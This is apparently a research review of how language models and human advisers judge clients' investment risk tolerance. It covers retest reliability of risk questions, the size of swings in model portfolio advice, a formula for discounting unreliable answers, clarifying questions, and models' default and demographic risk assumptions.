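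Human advisers also do not always recommend less risk to clients with less capacity to bear losses. Higher spending on its own should reduce that capacity, yet among the ten wealthy clients, advisers tended to recommend riskier portfolios to those who spent more, with a correlation of 0.20. The bigger spenders may also have been younger or had higher incomes, and ten clients are too few to separate these effects. If a model copied this pattern, its agreement with the advisers would not show that the pattern was sound.

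Comparing a chatbot with human advisers is most informative when the advisers agree with one another. If nearly all of 48 bankers rate a client 2 and the chatbot rates the same client 5, the chatbot has probably missed something. But if the bankers' ratings range from 1 to 5, any rating the chatbot gives will match at least one of theirs.

One client the Swiss bankers disagreed about in this way was a 24-year-old economics student who had inherited 350,000 francs. The student wants to keep "most" of the money as a backup until starting work in about three years, but also to invest it for the long term, before having children in about ten years. An adviser who plans for stocks to halve in value could put at most 29% of the money in stocks if "most" means 300,000 francs, and 86% if it means 200,000. Those shares correspond to ratings of about 2 and 4.5 on the study's scale. An adviser, human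 or not, would therefore have to ask the student how much they need to keep before recommending a portfolio.

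## Experiments that repeat the risk question to the same person

An adviser can ask the economics student how much money they need to keep. But people often answer the same question, including one about risk tolerance, differently on different days. A model that matches the portfolio closely to the answer will then give the same person different advice, even if their finances and attitudes haven't changed.

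*Retest reliability* is the correlation between people's answers to a question and their answers when researchers ask it again later. It is 1 if people keep the same positions relative to one another, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the later ones.

### How often people change their answer

In 2007 and 2009, the Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same American households to choose one of four statements, ranging from "not willing to take any financial risks" to a willingness to take substantial risks for substantial returns. Bakshi and colleagues analysed the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times. They also analysed 171 people in the Basel–Berlin Risk Study, who twice rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, about six months apart. The table also includes a third group, from the US Health and Retirement Study.

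| Question | People | Time between answers | Correlation | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four statements about risk | 3,712 | 2 years | 0.47 | 41% chose another statement |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 171 | 6 months | 0.57 | 36% moved two or more points |
| Choices between two jobs | 693 | 2 years | 0.27 | Almost half changed category |

The 2008 financial crisis happened between the first group's two interviews, so some of those people may really have become more or less cautious. However, the average answer hardly moved (from 1.72 to 1.83 on a scale of 1 to 4), which rules out a large general shift. The Basel–Berlin answers changed nearly as much as the first group's, without a crisis.

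The four statements are also vague, because each person must decide what "average" or "substantial" risk means. *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses* (Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro, 2008) examines a question with exact stakes. People chose between a job with a guaranteed income for life and a job with an equal chance of doubling that income or cutting it by a third. Follow-up questions made the possible cut larger or smaller. Answers still varied when the same people were asked again, as the last row of the table shows.

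Kimball and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in answers came from real differences in risk tolerance. On their scale, true risk tolerance had a standard deviation of 0.73, and errors that changed from one interview to the next had a standard deviation of 1.39. How each person understood the question caused another error, which recurred whenever they heard the same wording and had a standard deviation of 0.73. The variances are therefore 0.53, 1.93 and 0.53, so true risk tolerance accounted for only about 18% of the variation.

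Correcting for these errors greatly changes the portfolio that an answer implies. Someone who would risk having their income halved, but not cut by three quarters, appears to have a risk aversion of 1 or less. With the 5% excess return and 18% volatility used earlier, the Merton rule implies that this person should hold all their savings in stocks if they have no future income. After allowing for error, Kimball and colleagues estimate this person's risk tolerance (the inverse of risk aversion) at 0.30, which lowers the share in stocks to about 46%.

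Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined many such studies in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, covering 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. People's ratings of their own willingness to take risks had an average reliability of 0.61, compared with 0.25 for gambling tasks and similar tests of behaviour. Measures with several questions were more reliable than single questions, and answers agreed less as the time between them grew. Self-ratings correlated with behaviour in the tests at only about 0.1 or less, so a stable rating may still be a poor guide to how a person will act.

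### Errors and changes of mind

A person's answer may change because their risk tolerance has changed. In *How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?*, Sahm (2007) used the job question to follow 12,003 Americans aged 45 to 70 over ten years. Their risk tolerance fell modestly with age and rose when the economy improved, but losing a job, falling seriously ill or becoming richer or poorer had little effect. Lasting differences between people made up 73% of the variation that Sahm could explain. The unexplained temporary variation was more than ten times as large as the explained variation, and Sahm treated all of it as error, though some of it could be real change with causes the survey did not record.

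*Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) provides the clearest evidence that a person's risk tolerance can really change. It surveyed the same clients of a large Italian bank in 2007 and 2009, before and after the 2008 market crash. The share who wanted no financial risk rose from 16% to 43%. Clients who had become more risk averse were four times as likely as the others to sell their stocks at the worst moment of the crisis, so their new answers matched their behavior.

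Guiso and colleagues think fear may explain much of the change, because risk aversion also rose among clients who had lost nothing and among retirees with public pensions. In a separate experiment, students who watched five minutes of a horror film would give up 27% more in expected winnings to avoid a gamble than students who had not seen it.

Retest reliability doesn't distinguish between a lasting change of attitude, a passing fear and a careless click. It also misses errors that people repeat. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* examines one possible cause of such errors in robo-adviser questionnaires, the order of the answers. If a form always lists the boldest answer first and this leads some people to choose it, they may choose it again a year later and look perfectly reliable.

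### The same household with two different answers

Bakshi and colleagues measured how these changes affect a model's advice. They drew 800 households with at least $5,000 in financial assets from the 2007–2009 survey and wrote two requests for each. Both requests gave the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007. The only difference was that one used the person's 2007 answer to the risk question and the other used their 2009 answer.

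One request described a 46-year-old with a high school diploma, an income of $43,000, a net worth of $219,000 and $37,000 in financial assets, who was willing to take average risks. Seven models had to reply with only the percentage of the financial assets to hold in stocks.

The main measure is the *swing*, the average absolute change in the recommended stock share when the researchers replace a person's first answer with their later one. Increases and decreases do not cancel out, so if the recommended share rises from 30% to 60% for one household and falls from 60% to 30% for another, the swing is 30 points. The researchers also sent the same request twice for each of the first 200 households to see how much the advice changed by chance.

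| Model | Swing, all households | Swing if the answer changed | Identical request twice | Change per answer level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 | 28.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 | 28.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 | 28.0 |
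| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 | 27.8 |

All figures are percentage points. The swing for all households is less than half the swing for those who changed their answer, because most people gave the same answer both times. Depending on the model, the recommended stock share moved by 20 points or more for 23% to 35% of households. For the 46-year-old, a change of 35 points would move about $13,000 into or out of stocks.

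These models' advice is unstable only when the client's answer changes, as it does for about four people in ten. A developer who tested the models by sending the same request repeatedly would therefore conclude that they were very stable.

The wording of the rest of the request made little difference. Bakshi and colleagues told the models to act in the client's best interest, rewrote the profile in the client's own voice, and asked for a split between stocks, bonds and cash instead of one number. None of these versions changed any model's swing by more than 2.5 points. The six-month answers from the Basel–Berlin study produced swings of 11.2 to 17.7 points, so the result does not depend on the 2008 crisis.

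A fuller client profile might reduce the swing, but stated risk tolerance still affected the stock share most when Ross and Lo gave models many more facts.

When the researchers gave each household every answer from 0 to 10, the recommended stock share rose in almost a straight line through the middle of the scale and flattened near the top. Each step changed the share by 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points, so a person whose answer moves two points will see a change of roughly 11 to 16 percentage points. More than a third of the Basel–Berlin participants moved at least two points in six months.

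Recommending no stocks to anyone who answered 0, as two models did, is reasonable if 0 means the client refuses all risk. But a client who picked 0 carelessly would get the same recommendation, even if the other facts strongly supported owning some stocks.

Actual investors' portfolios vary much less with their answers than the models' advice does. With the same facts held constant, one step on the 0–10 scale is associated with a difference of 0.9 percentage points in the share held in stocks. In the 2007–2009 survey, one level on the four-level question is associated with a difference of 10.4 points, compared with 19.5 to 28.5 points in the models' advice. This is weak evidence that the models respond too strongly, because many people rarely adjust their portfolios and might benefit from advice to do so.

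Human advisers may pass on less of the instability in a client's risk answers than language models do. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rumpf and colleagues, which found that one language model was about three times as sensitive to declared risk tolerance as human advisers were. But a client who saw two human advisers could receive different portfolios for reasons unrelated to either answer.

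### Why the swings are largest for clients under 40

The average swing was 20.4 points for clients under 40 and 10.0 points for those aged 60 or over. Younger clients changed their answers more often (53% of those under 40, compared with 34% of those aged 60 or over). The models also responded more strongly to younger clients' answers. Each step on the 0–10 scale changed the stock share by 8.4 points for clients under 40 and 5.2 points for those aged 60 or over, whose maximum was lower.

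Portfolio theory gives some reason for this difference. Future earnings magnify the effect of a real change in risk aversion on a young worker's portfolio, at least until the portfolio is 100% in stocks. They magnify the effect of an error in the same way, so a strong response suits young clients who have changed their minds but harms those who answered carelessly.

Poorer households also had larger swings, at 17.1 points for the poorest third and 11.2 points for the richest. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers compared households of similar age, income and education. The poorest third was younger, and 62% of its changed answers involved the most cautious statement, for which the models recommend almost no stocks.

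### How much an unreliable answer should count

If an answer contains some information and some error, an adviser should respond to it, but less than to a perfect measurement. Bakshi and colleagues calculate how much less with classical test theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unreliable test scores. They treat each answer, x, as the person's true attitude, t, plus noise, e:

**x = t + e**

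The calculation uses two figures. The first is the reliability, ρ, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true attitudes. Bakshi and colleagues set it to the retest correlation, 0.47. The second is R², the share of the variation that the other facts about the client can predict. In the survey, those facts are age, education, income and wealth, and R² is 0.21.

Suppose the answers have a total variance of 100.

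1. True attitudes account for 47 of it, and noise accounts for the other 53.
2. The client's other facts predict 21. Since noise is unrelated to those facts, the whole 21 belongs to true attitudes.
3. Removing the predictable part leaves a variance of 79, made up of 26 from attitudes and 53 from noise.
4. When a client's answer differs from what the other facts predict, the best estimate is that 26/79 of the difference, or 33%, reflects the client's attitude.

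Written with symbols, the share to keep is:

**λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33**

For example, suppose people with a client's age, education, income and wealth give an average answer of 2 on the four-level scale, and the client answers 3. The best estimate of the client's attitude is 2 + 0.33 × 1 = 2.33. If a model changes the stock share by 28 points for each level, it should change this client's share by about 9 points.

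The formula gives less weight to the client's own answer when the other facts predict people's answers better. If the other facts predict nothing, R² is 0 and the weight equals the full reliability of 0.47.

The Merton rule gives an estimate of how much this discount saves. A client with $60,000, no future income and a risk aversion of 4 should hold 39% in stocks. If the client ticks the wrong box and the model recommends 67%, the extra 28 points cost the client the equivalent of about 0.5% a year, or $300. With the discount, the error is about 9 points. Because the cost grows with the square of the error, it falls to about $35 a year.

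But if the client's attitude has really changed and 67% is now right, the discounted advice is 19 points too low, which costs about $80 a year. An adviser who cannot tell whether the change is real has to risk one of these errors or ask the client.

### Whether the models respond too much

A model might already discount the client's answer as unreliable. To test this, Bakshi and colleagues told the models that answers to the risk question were very reliable and that almost everyone gave the same answer again years later. A model that normally discounted the answer should then have responded much more strongly to it.

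For five of the seven models, the normal response was 96% to 100% as strong as the response with the message about reliability. The figure was 89% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the formula, it would be only 33%. By that standard, the models' swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as they should have been.

That conclusion depends on five assumptions:

- an answer is the true attitude plus noise that is unrelated to the attitude;
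- the noise is also unrelated to the client's other facts;
- the recommended stock share changes in a straight line with the answer and the other facts;
- the retest correlation measures the reliability of the answer;
- the response to an answer described as very reliable is the model's full response to the client's attitude.

The first and third can only be approximately true, because somebody who really refuses all risk can err only in the bolder direction, and a recommended stock share cannot fall below zero. The researchers repeated the analysis treating the four statements as rough divisions of a continuous scale, and the models' swings were still 2.0 to 2.7 times the recommended size.

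The fourth assumption matters more. If many people really changed their attitudes between 2007 and 2009, a correlation of 0.47 understates the reliability of each answer. The next table shows how the result changes with higher correlations, including the 0.57 from the Basel–Berlin study. The last column divides each model's swing by the size the formula allows and shows the range from the lowest model to the highest.

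| Assumed reliability | Share of the response to keep | A 28-point response becomes | Actual swing / justified swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.33 | 9 points | 2.4 to 3.3 |
| 0.57 | 0.46 | 13 points | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.49 | 14 points | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 17 points | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 21 points | 1.1 to 1.5 |

At a reliability of 0.80, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is statistically compatible with the formula, but the other six models still respond 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly as they should. Bakshi and colleagues know of no single risk question that reaches 0.80. At 0.61, the average reliability that Bagaïni and colleagues found for self-ratings, most models would be responding about twice as strongly as they should.

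Errors that people repeat bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because a retest cannot distinguish them from true attitudes. In the model of Kimball and colleagues, two answers to the original job question would have an underlying correlation of 0.36, only half of which comes from true risk tolerance. Their question is harder to understand than the four statements, so the same proportion may not apply. But if the true reliability of the four-statement question were 0.30 instead of 0.47, a 28-point response should shrink to about 3 points.

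The evidence that the models respond too strongly is therefore good but not conclusive, and the exact multiple is uncertain. The formula also assumes that each model's own view of how attitude to risk should affect a portfolio is correct, so a model that recommends too few stocks to everyone could still pass the test perfectly.

### A warning that the answer is unreliable

The easiest remedy is to tell the model about the problem. Bakshi and colleagues added a sentence to the request saying that answers to the risk question were not very reliable and that about four in ten people chose a different statement a couple of years later.

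The warning reduced the swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points in six models and by 1.4 points in GPT-6.1 Sol. Judged by the swing alone, it worked well for Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose swing fell from 11.2 to 5.2 points, close to the 4.6 points the formula gives for that model.

But the warning also changed how much risk the models recommended. The average stock share rose from 4% to 22% for clients who were unwilling to take any financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 percentage points for clients at the two boldest levels. The formula moves each client towards the attitude that their other facts predict, and changes the average recommendation by only about 2 points. The models instead moved everybody towards a standard middle portfolio and gave more weight to age. Since cautious answers are common, the average stock share rose by 3.1 to 8.8 points in six models.

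For the 46-year-old with $37,000, going from 4% to 22% in stocks raises the amount invested in them from about $1,500 to $8,100. If stocks halved in value, the client, who had said they would accept no risk, would lose about $4,100 instead of $700.

A company that wants to give less weight to clients' answers could do so in its own software and pass the adjusted score to the model. Bakshi and colleagues recommend this over a warning in the prompt, because the company can then check the size of the adjustment and explain it to the client.

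### Asking more questions about money

Another remedy is to collect more evidence about the client's attitude to risk. The researchers gave the models the Basel–Berlin participants' answers to three more questions, about how likely they were to invest part of their income in a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds.

The swing fell by 1.5 to 5.4 points in six models, but a model can also lower its swing by giving everyone similar advice. Bakshi and colleagues therefore divided the swing by the standard deviation of the advice across clients, which compares the instability with the differences between clients. They detected no change in that ratio for six of the seven models. The models mostly recommended fewer stocks, by 5.8 to 12.1 points on average, and distinguished less between clients.

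Better questions might work, because the three that the researchers used concern particular products, and somebody can dislike government bonds for reasons other than risk tolerance. If three equally good questions about the same attitude each had a reliability of 0.47, their average would have a reliability of 0.73 under a standard formula. In the example with a variance of 100, averaging would cut the noise variance from 53 to about 18. An adviser could then keep about 60% (26/44) of the response instead of 33%.

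Longer tests can be more reliable. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* reports a six-month retest reliability of 0.85 for a general risk score built from 39 measures in the Basel–Berlin study. Few people would complete all 39 before asking a chatbot about their savings, and the score also covers risks unrelated to money.

### One clarifying question

Asking about a changed answer affects only the clients who gave one, while a warning or a longer form affects every client, including those whose first answer was accurate. US regulators have encouraged such checks for years. In 2017, SEC staff suggested that robo-advisers consider whether they had taken steps to address inconsistent answers, according to the National Law Review summary. InvestmentNews' *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance* mentions pop-up boxes that warn clients when new information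 conflicts with what they entered earlier.

Bakshi and colleagues tested a clarifying question on 200 of their households. Each request showed the person's 2007 answer as their previous one, together with an answer for today. The researchers wrote three versions of what happened next:

- today's answer matches the previous one, and the client confirms it;
- today's answer is one level away, and the client explains that they misunderstood the statements and that the previous answer still holds;
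- today's answer is one level away, and the client says that the change is deliberate.

The adviser always asked which statement best described the client's willingness to take risk now and why it differed from the previous answer. The researchers wrote the client's replies. Good advice should stay the same after a misunderstanding and change after a deliberate decision. The table gives the average for the seven models, in percentage points of stock share.

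| Method | Change after a misunderstanding | Change after a deliberate decision |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without asking | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Warning that answers are unreliable | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Clarifying question and reply | 1.9 | 36.8 |
| Same question and reply in a single message | 2.0 | 36.2 |

Without the clarifying question, the models could not tell the two cases apart, because they received the same request in both. The warning roughly halved the change in both cases. The clarifying question almost eliminated the unwanted change and kept all of the wanted change. The single message worked about as well as the conversation, so the benefit came from the client's explanation rather than the exchange itself.

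Claude Sonnet 5.5 also responded more strongly to a confirmed change (32.4 points) than to one it had not asked about (22.9). The researchers found a similar gap when they told it that answers were very reliable. Both results suggest that this model already discounts doubtful answers somewhat, although the clarification test also showed it the client's previous answer.

### What scripted replies cannot show

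The result shows that models can use a clear explanation, but because the clients were scripted, it does not show that real clients will provide one. The adviser's question allowed for three explanations (a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty), but none of the scripted clients was uncertain. A real person might reply that they are a bit more nervous than last year and don't remember what they chose.

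The script also supplied a previous answer, which a chatbot would not have for a first-time user. Without one, the model may have no reason to suspect a mistake. The researchers wrote the question, whereas an ordinary chatbot would have to decide to ask it. They also decided which changes were mistakes, so the test does not estimate how many of the real changes between 2007 and 2009 were errors.

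In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) studied how people react when shown that their answers conflict. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about retirement investments, and presented some of the choices in two different ways. When a student's two answers disagreed, the researchers showed the student both answers and let them change one, both or neither.

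The 237 students who came back for a second session revised 46.0% of their inconsistent choices. They revised only 1.9% of choices that already agreed, so the invitation to reconsider did not by itself make them change their answers. By the end of the second session, the estimated variance of the response error had fallen by 70%, with no sign of a systematic shift towards more or less caution.

This supports asking clients about contradictions, but the results are less clear than the scripted ones. On average, the students left more than half of their inconsistent choices unchanged when the researchers showed them the conflict. Benjamin and colleagues also worry that some students revised an answer because the question implied they should. A client could react the same way to a chatbot that asks whether today's answer was a misunderstanding. The students also received $40.25 per session and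 usually spent about an hour on it, and most chatbot users are likely to be less patient.

### When steadier advice overrides the client

The discount formula treats a client's statement as an imperfect measurement. This is harder to justify for willingness to take risk than for risk capacity. An adviser can often judge better than the client how large a loss the client can afford, but the client has more authority over how much risk they want to take. An adviser who replaces the client's statement with a prediction from age and income is partly substituting other people's preferences for the client's.

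The argument for discounting a client's answer is that an accidental answer doesn't express a preference. Two clients might both say they will take no risk, one because they have always hated losses and the other because they misread the question. A model that recommends 22% in stocks overrides the first client's preference and partly corrects the second client's mistake. A single answer from each client isn't enough to tell them apart, so Bakshi and colleagues favour collecting more information over trusting the client less.

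An adviser who follows a client's mistaken refusal of all risk can cost the client money. In the earlier Merton rule example, a client with a risk aversion of 4 who held no stocks gave up the equivalent of 0.96% a year. But a client who loses money after refusing risk has a stronger complaint than one who earned less than they might have, because the adviser ignored an explicit limit. The adviser therefore has good reason to ask before raising the stock share above what a client says they will accept, and to tell the client openly when still recommending more than that.

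Benjamin and colleagues argue that a choice people make after noticing and considering their own inconsistencies is closer to what they would want after full deliberation, and so is a better basis for advice. On this view, a clarifying question doesn't override clients, provided they can keep both answers if they wish.

The principle works less well for a frightened client. After a crash, someone who had always accepted average risk might refuse all risk and, when the chatbot asks, truthfully say the change is deliberate. The models in the scripted test would then cut the stock share about as much as they would for a lasting change, and the client would sell after prices had fallen. Giving the answer less weight might protect this client from a passing fear, but it would also overrule someone whose attitude had changed for good. An adviser could ask what prompted the change and whether the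 client expects to feel the same way in a year, but Bakshi and colleagues did not test these questions.

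## Models that infer or ask about risk tolerance

A client who asks "I'm 40 and have $60,000 in savings, how should I invest it?" has not stated a risk tolerance. The model can ask about it, or it can recommend a portfolio by assuming a tolerance based on people in general or on what it knows about the client.

### What models assume when told nothing

Cho and colleagues had three models each fill in Schwab's questionnaire 100 times, in a new conversation every time. The default prompt told the model only to suppose that it was an individual investor. Other prompts described the investor as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. The table gives the average risk score out of 40.

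| Model | No description | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.7 | 11.4 | 21.7 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.0 | 9.7 | 17.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 19.7 | 9.0 | 21.8 | 38.5 |

When given no description, GPT-4o usually came out as a moderately aggressive investor, and Gemini and Llama as moderate ones. Schwab's model portfolios hold 80% in stocks for moderately aggressive investors and 60% for moderate ones. Gemini gave consistent answers throughout, while GPT-4o's varied the most.

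In all but seven of the 300 default questionnaires, the imaginary investor could also leave the money alone for at least five years. The default therefore includes an assumption about risk capacity, which would be wrong for someone who needs the money for a house deposit next spring but doesn't say so.

The described investors scored in the right order, but the test is easy because one question asks how much risk the investor is willing to take. The models also inferred time horizons that the description didn't support. Gemini gave the risk-seeking investor a shorter horizon than the risk-averse one (a score of 10 against 18), while GPT-4o gave the risk-seeking investor a longer one (17.8 against 12.3).

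Wang, Li and Chen (2025) found a similar default in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, using a different form, the 13-question Grable–Lytton scale. Six small open models all scored "average" when the prompt was neutral. But when the same models chose between lotteries, the formula that best fitted their choices varied between models, and each model's best formula predicted 94% of the choices for one model but only 60% for another. Models that score "average" on a questionnaire can therefore behave quite differently from one another.

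### Choosing for oneself and choosing for a client

When a model answers a questionnaire as an investor, its score doesn't show how it would advise a client. A human adviser who enjoys risk, for example, might still recommend a cautious portfolio to a stranger. The three models that Cho and colleagues tested are also several generations old.

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations in nine models, most of them recent. Each model chose between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even-odds gamble that paid ten tokens on average. The prompt said the tokens would go to the model itself, to another AI or to a human whose preferences the model had to estimate. The researchers found the guaranteed amount at which each model stopped gambling. A model that chose only by average payout would stop at about 9.5, because the guaranteed amounts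 were whole numbers.

Five of the nine models were more cautious for a human than for themselves. Kimi K3's switching point fell from 9.6 to 7.8 tokens, Claude Opus 5's from 9.1 to 8.0 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 9.5 to 9.1. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, made no meaningful distinction. Most people are somewhat averse to risk, so it is sensible to assume that a stranger is too, but the models evidently differ in how much risk aversion they assume.

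The default also changes with the amount of money. In gambles that paid either half or one and a half times the average payout, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted a discount of about 10% for certainty when the average was $10 and 24% when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's discount rose from nothing to about 8%. A person with no other money and a risk aversion of 2 would accept a 25% discount and, under the Merton rule with the earlier assumptions, should hold 77% in stocks. Sonnet's choice at $10 million is therefore still fairly bold by the standards of portfolio theory, though it would imply more caution in someone with other savings.

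The subject of the decision also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to risk-neutral in most realistic scenarios, such as medicine and farming, but strongly risk-averse when managing a pension fund for teachers. The choice was between a certain return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. Claude Opus 5 was also risk-averse here, and in a sample reply it pointed out that retirees have little ability to absorb a shortfall, which is an argument about risk capacity. Mikaelson and colleagues note that a model's explanation may not reveal what caused its choice. Still, the pension result suggests that neither lotteries nor questionnaires reliably predict the risk tolerance a model will assume when someone asks about retirement savings.

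Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) had earlier attributed models' caution to training. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, they asked 30 models to describe their own attitude to risk and to say how much of $10 they would bet on a 50% chance of doubling it. The answers ranged from risk-averse to risk-loving, but more were risk-averse. They then trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to be more harmless, helpful and honest. Afterwards, 98% of its answers were risk-averse, and it shifted money from an S&P 500 fund to Treasury notes. Telling it to be risk-loving did not easily reverse the change.

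That result is now mostly of historical interest. Successive OpenAI models have moved from risk aversion towards neutrality in the token gambles, so training a model to be safe and helpful does not have to make it cautious. In the experiments with invented clients, models from leading developers also respond strongly when a client says they want risk.

A model's own attitude to risk may be fairly stable. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people tasks in drone navigation, hospital triage and investing. Five of the models ranked in the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The models' attitudes covered a narrower range than the people's. If a model used its own attitude whenever a client gave none, clients with very different attitudes would receive similar portfolios. The experiment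 did not test this, as it included no clients.

### Guesses from age, wealth and experience

Models can also base the assumption on what they know about the person. Cho and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with investors described only by their age, wealth or experience. These are the average risk scores for the groups at each end:

| Description of the investor | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
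|---|---|---|---|
| In their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Professional experience | 26.8 | 26.0 | 24.1 |
| No experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Wealth affected Gemini's scores almost as much as risk attitude did. Gemini scored the richer investor 23 points above the poorer one, and the gap between the risk-seeking and risk-averse investors was 24 points.

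Part of this comes from the form, which gives up to 14 points for knowledge and past holdings regardless of the investor's attitude to losses. But at least 9 of Gemini's 23 points, and nearly 10 of Llama's 24, must have come from the questions about willingness, reactions to a loss and acceptable returns, so the models answered as if richer people were also more willing to take risks.

In an experiment in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), models labelled invented people as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The labels became more cautious with age and differed between men and women, broadly in line with research on humans. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that gendered prompts had modest but statistically significant stereotype effects on models' economic decisions. The chatbots that Hens and Nordlie compared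 with Swiss bankers also relied on generalisations about young people.

A generalisation can be true on average and still be a poor guide to one client. With the figures that Bakshi and colleagues used in their discount formula, age, education, income and wealth predict 0.21/0.47, or about 45%, of the variation in people's true attitudes to risk. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained share, and the square root of 0.55 is 0.74. An adviser who used all four facts would therefore reduce the typical error by only about a quarter, compared with assuming that everyone had average tolerance.

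By that standard, wealth alone should affect an estimate of someone's risk tolerance far less than their own description of it does, but Gemini gave the two almost equal weight.

Guessing risk tolerance from a client's finances also removes a safeguard, because tolerance and capacity no longer limit the stock share separately. A rich client who hates losses will appear to have high capacity and high tolerance, so neither will limit it.

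### Scoring risk appetite with a formula

Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI for Finance*, gave models much fuller profiles and tried to define a correct answer. They wrote 43 client summaries and repeated each one with two male and two female names in each of ten countries, making 1,720 profiles. Each profile covered 16 features of the client's finances, goals and experience. They assigned points to each feature and added them up, without counting gender or country.

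For example, clients under 30 receive 2 points and those over 50 generally receive none. Debts below 20% of assets add 2 points, and debts above 40% subtract 2. A client with a total of 5 or less counts as conservative, 6 to 15 as moderate, and 16 to 28 as aggressive.

Eight models scored every profile. The researchers compared each model's average with an "ideal" of −5 for conservative clients, 10 for moderate ones and 21.5 for aggressive ones. A positive number in the table means the model's average was above the ideal.

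| Model | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +7.3 | +1.8 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | +12.7 | +4.2 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +10.3 | +2.9 | −0.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +8.5 | +2.5 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +8.1 | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +7.0 | +2.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +8.9 | +4.9 | +1.1 |
| Mistral Small | +11.5 | +4.2 | −0.3 |

At face value, every model greatly overestimated conservative clients' risk appetite, which would be more dangerous than underestimating it. GPT-4o mini rated them 7.7 on average, which is in the moderate range.

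But the ideals are exactly the midpoints of ranges from −15 to 5, 5 to 15 and 15 to 28, where −15 is the lowest possible score given in the prompt, so they are probably not the average correct scores. If the conservative profiles actually averaged 2 points, a model that scored every one of them perfectly would appear to be wrong by 7 points, the same as the best model in the table. Comparing each prediction with that profile's own correct score would avoid the problem.

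The prompt also left models to guess part of the scoring, because it listed the possible points for most features without the thresholds. For example, it listed 2, 1 or 0 points for age but didn't give the age limits. For monthly investing, the prompt awarded a point to clients who invested more than 20% of their income, while the paper describes a rule that rewards those who invest less than 10%.

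More fundamentally, the formula mostly measures capacity for risk. The client's investment strategy, the feature closest to willingness, can change the total by 3 points out of a range of 43. A young, rich client with no debts and top marks on everything else would score 28 with a speculative strategy and 25 with a conservative one, and both scores count as aggressive. This follows from Chawla and colleagues' definition of risk appetite as willingness and capacity together, but a model that matched the formula perfectly could recommend an aggressive portfolio to someone who had asked for safety.

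The comparison between countries and genders doesn't depend on the ideals, because the financial facts were the same. The models often gave higher scores to Nigerian and Indonesian clients and lower scores to Australian and Indian ones. These gaps were small. The largest was GPT-4o's, with averages of 10.9 for China and 12.0 for Indonesia. A one-point difference changes the category only for clients at a boundary. Differences between men and women changed direction from country to country. The researchers give no significance tests, and each gender in each country had only 86 profiles spread over three categories, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Their conclusion that the models' inconsistency violates regulations is stronger than this evidence supports.

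### Asking the client

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, had real people talk to a model that tried to find out what they wanted. They recruited 64 people at a university and used data from 60. The adviser was Llama 3.1 8B, which was small even for late 2024, when the conversations took place.

Each participant read a story of 150 to 200 words about an investor and answered questions as that investor. One investor wanted growth and liked healthcare companies, another wanted steady income, and a third took risks on undervalued companies. Each story conveyed three preferences indirectly. The model asked questions until it judged that it had enough information, which took a median of about five minutes. A human financial expert did the same task with three participants per investor.

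| Investor | Preferences the expert identified | Preferences the model identified |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented | 78% | 78% |
| Conservative, seeking income | 89% | 82% |
| Risk-taking, undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |
| Average | 85% | 70% |

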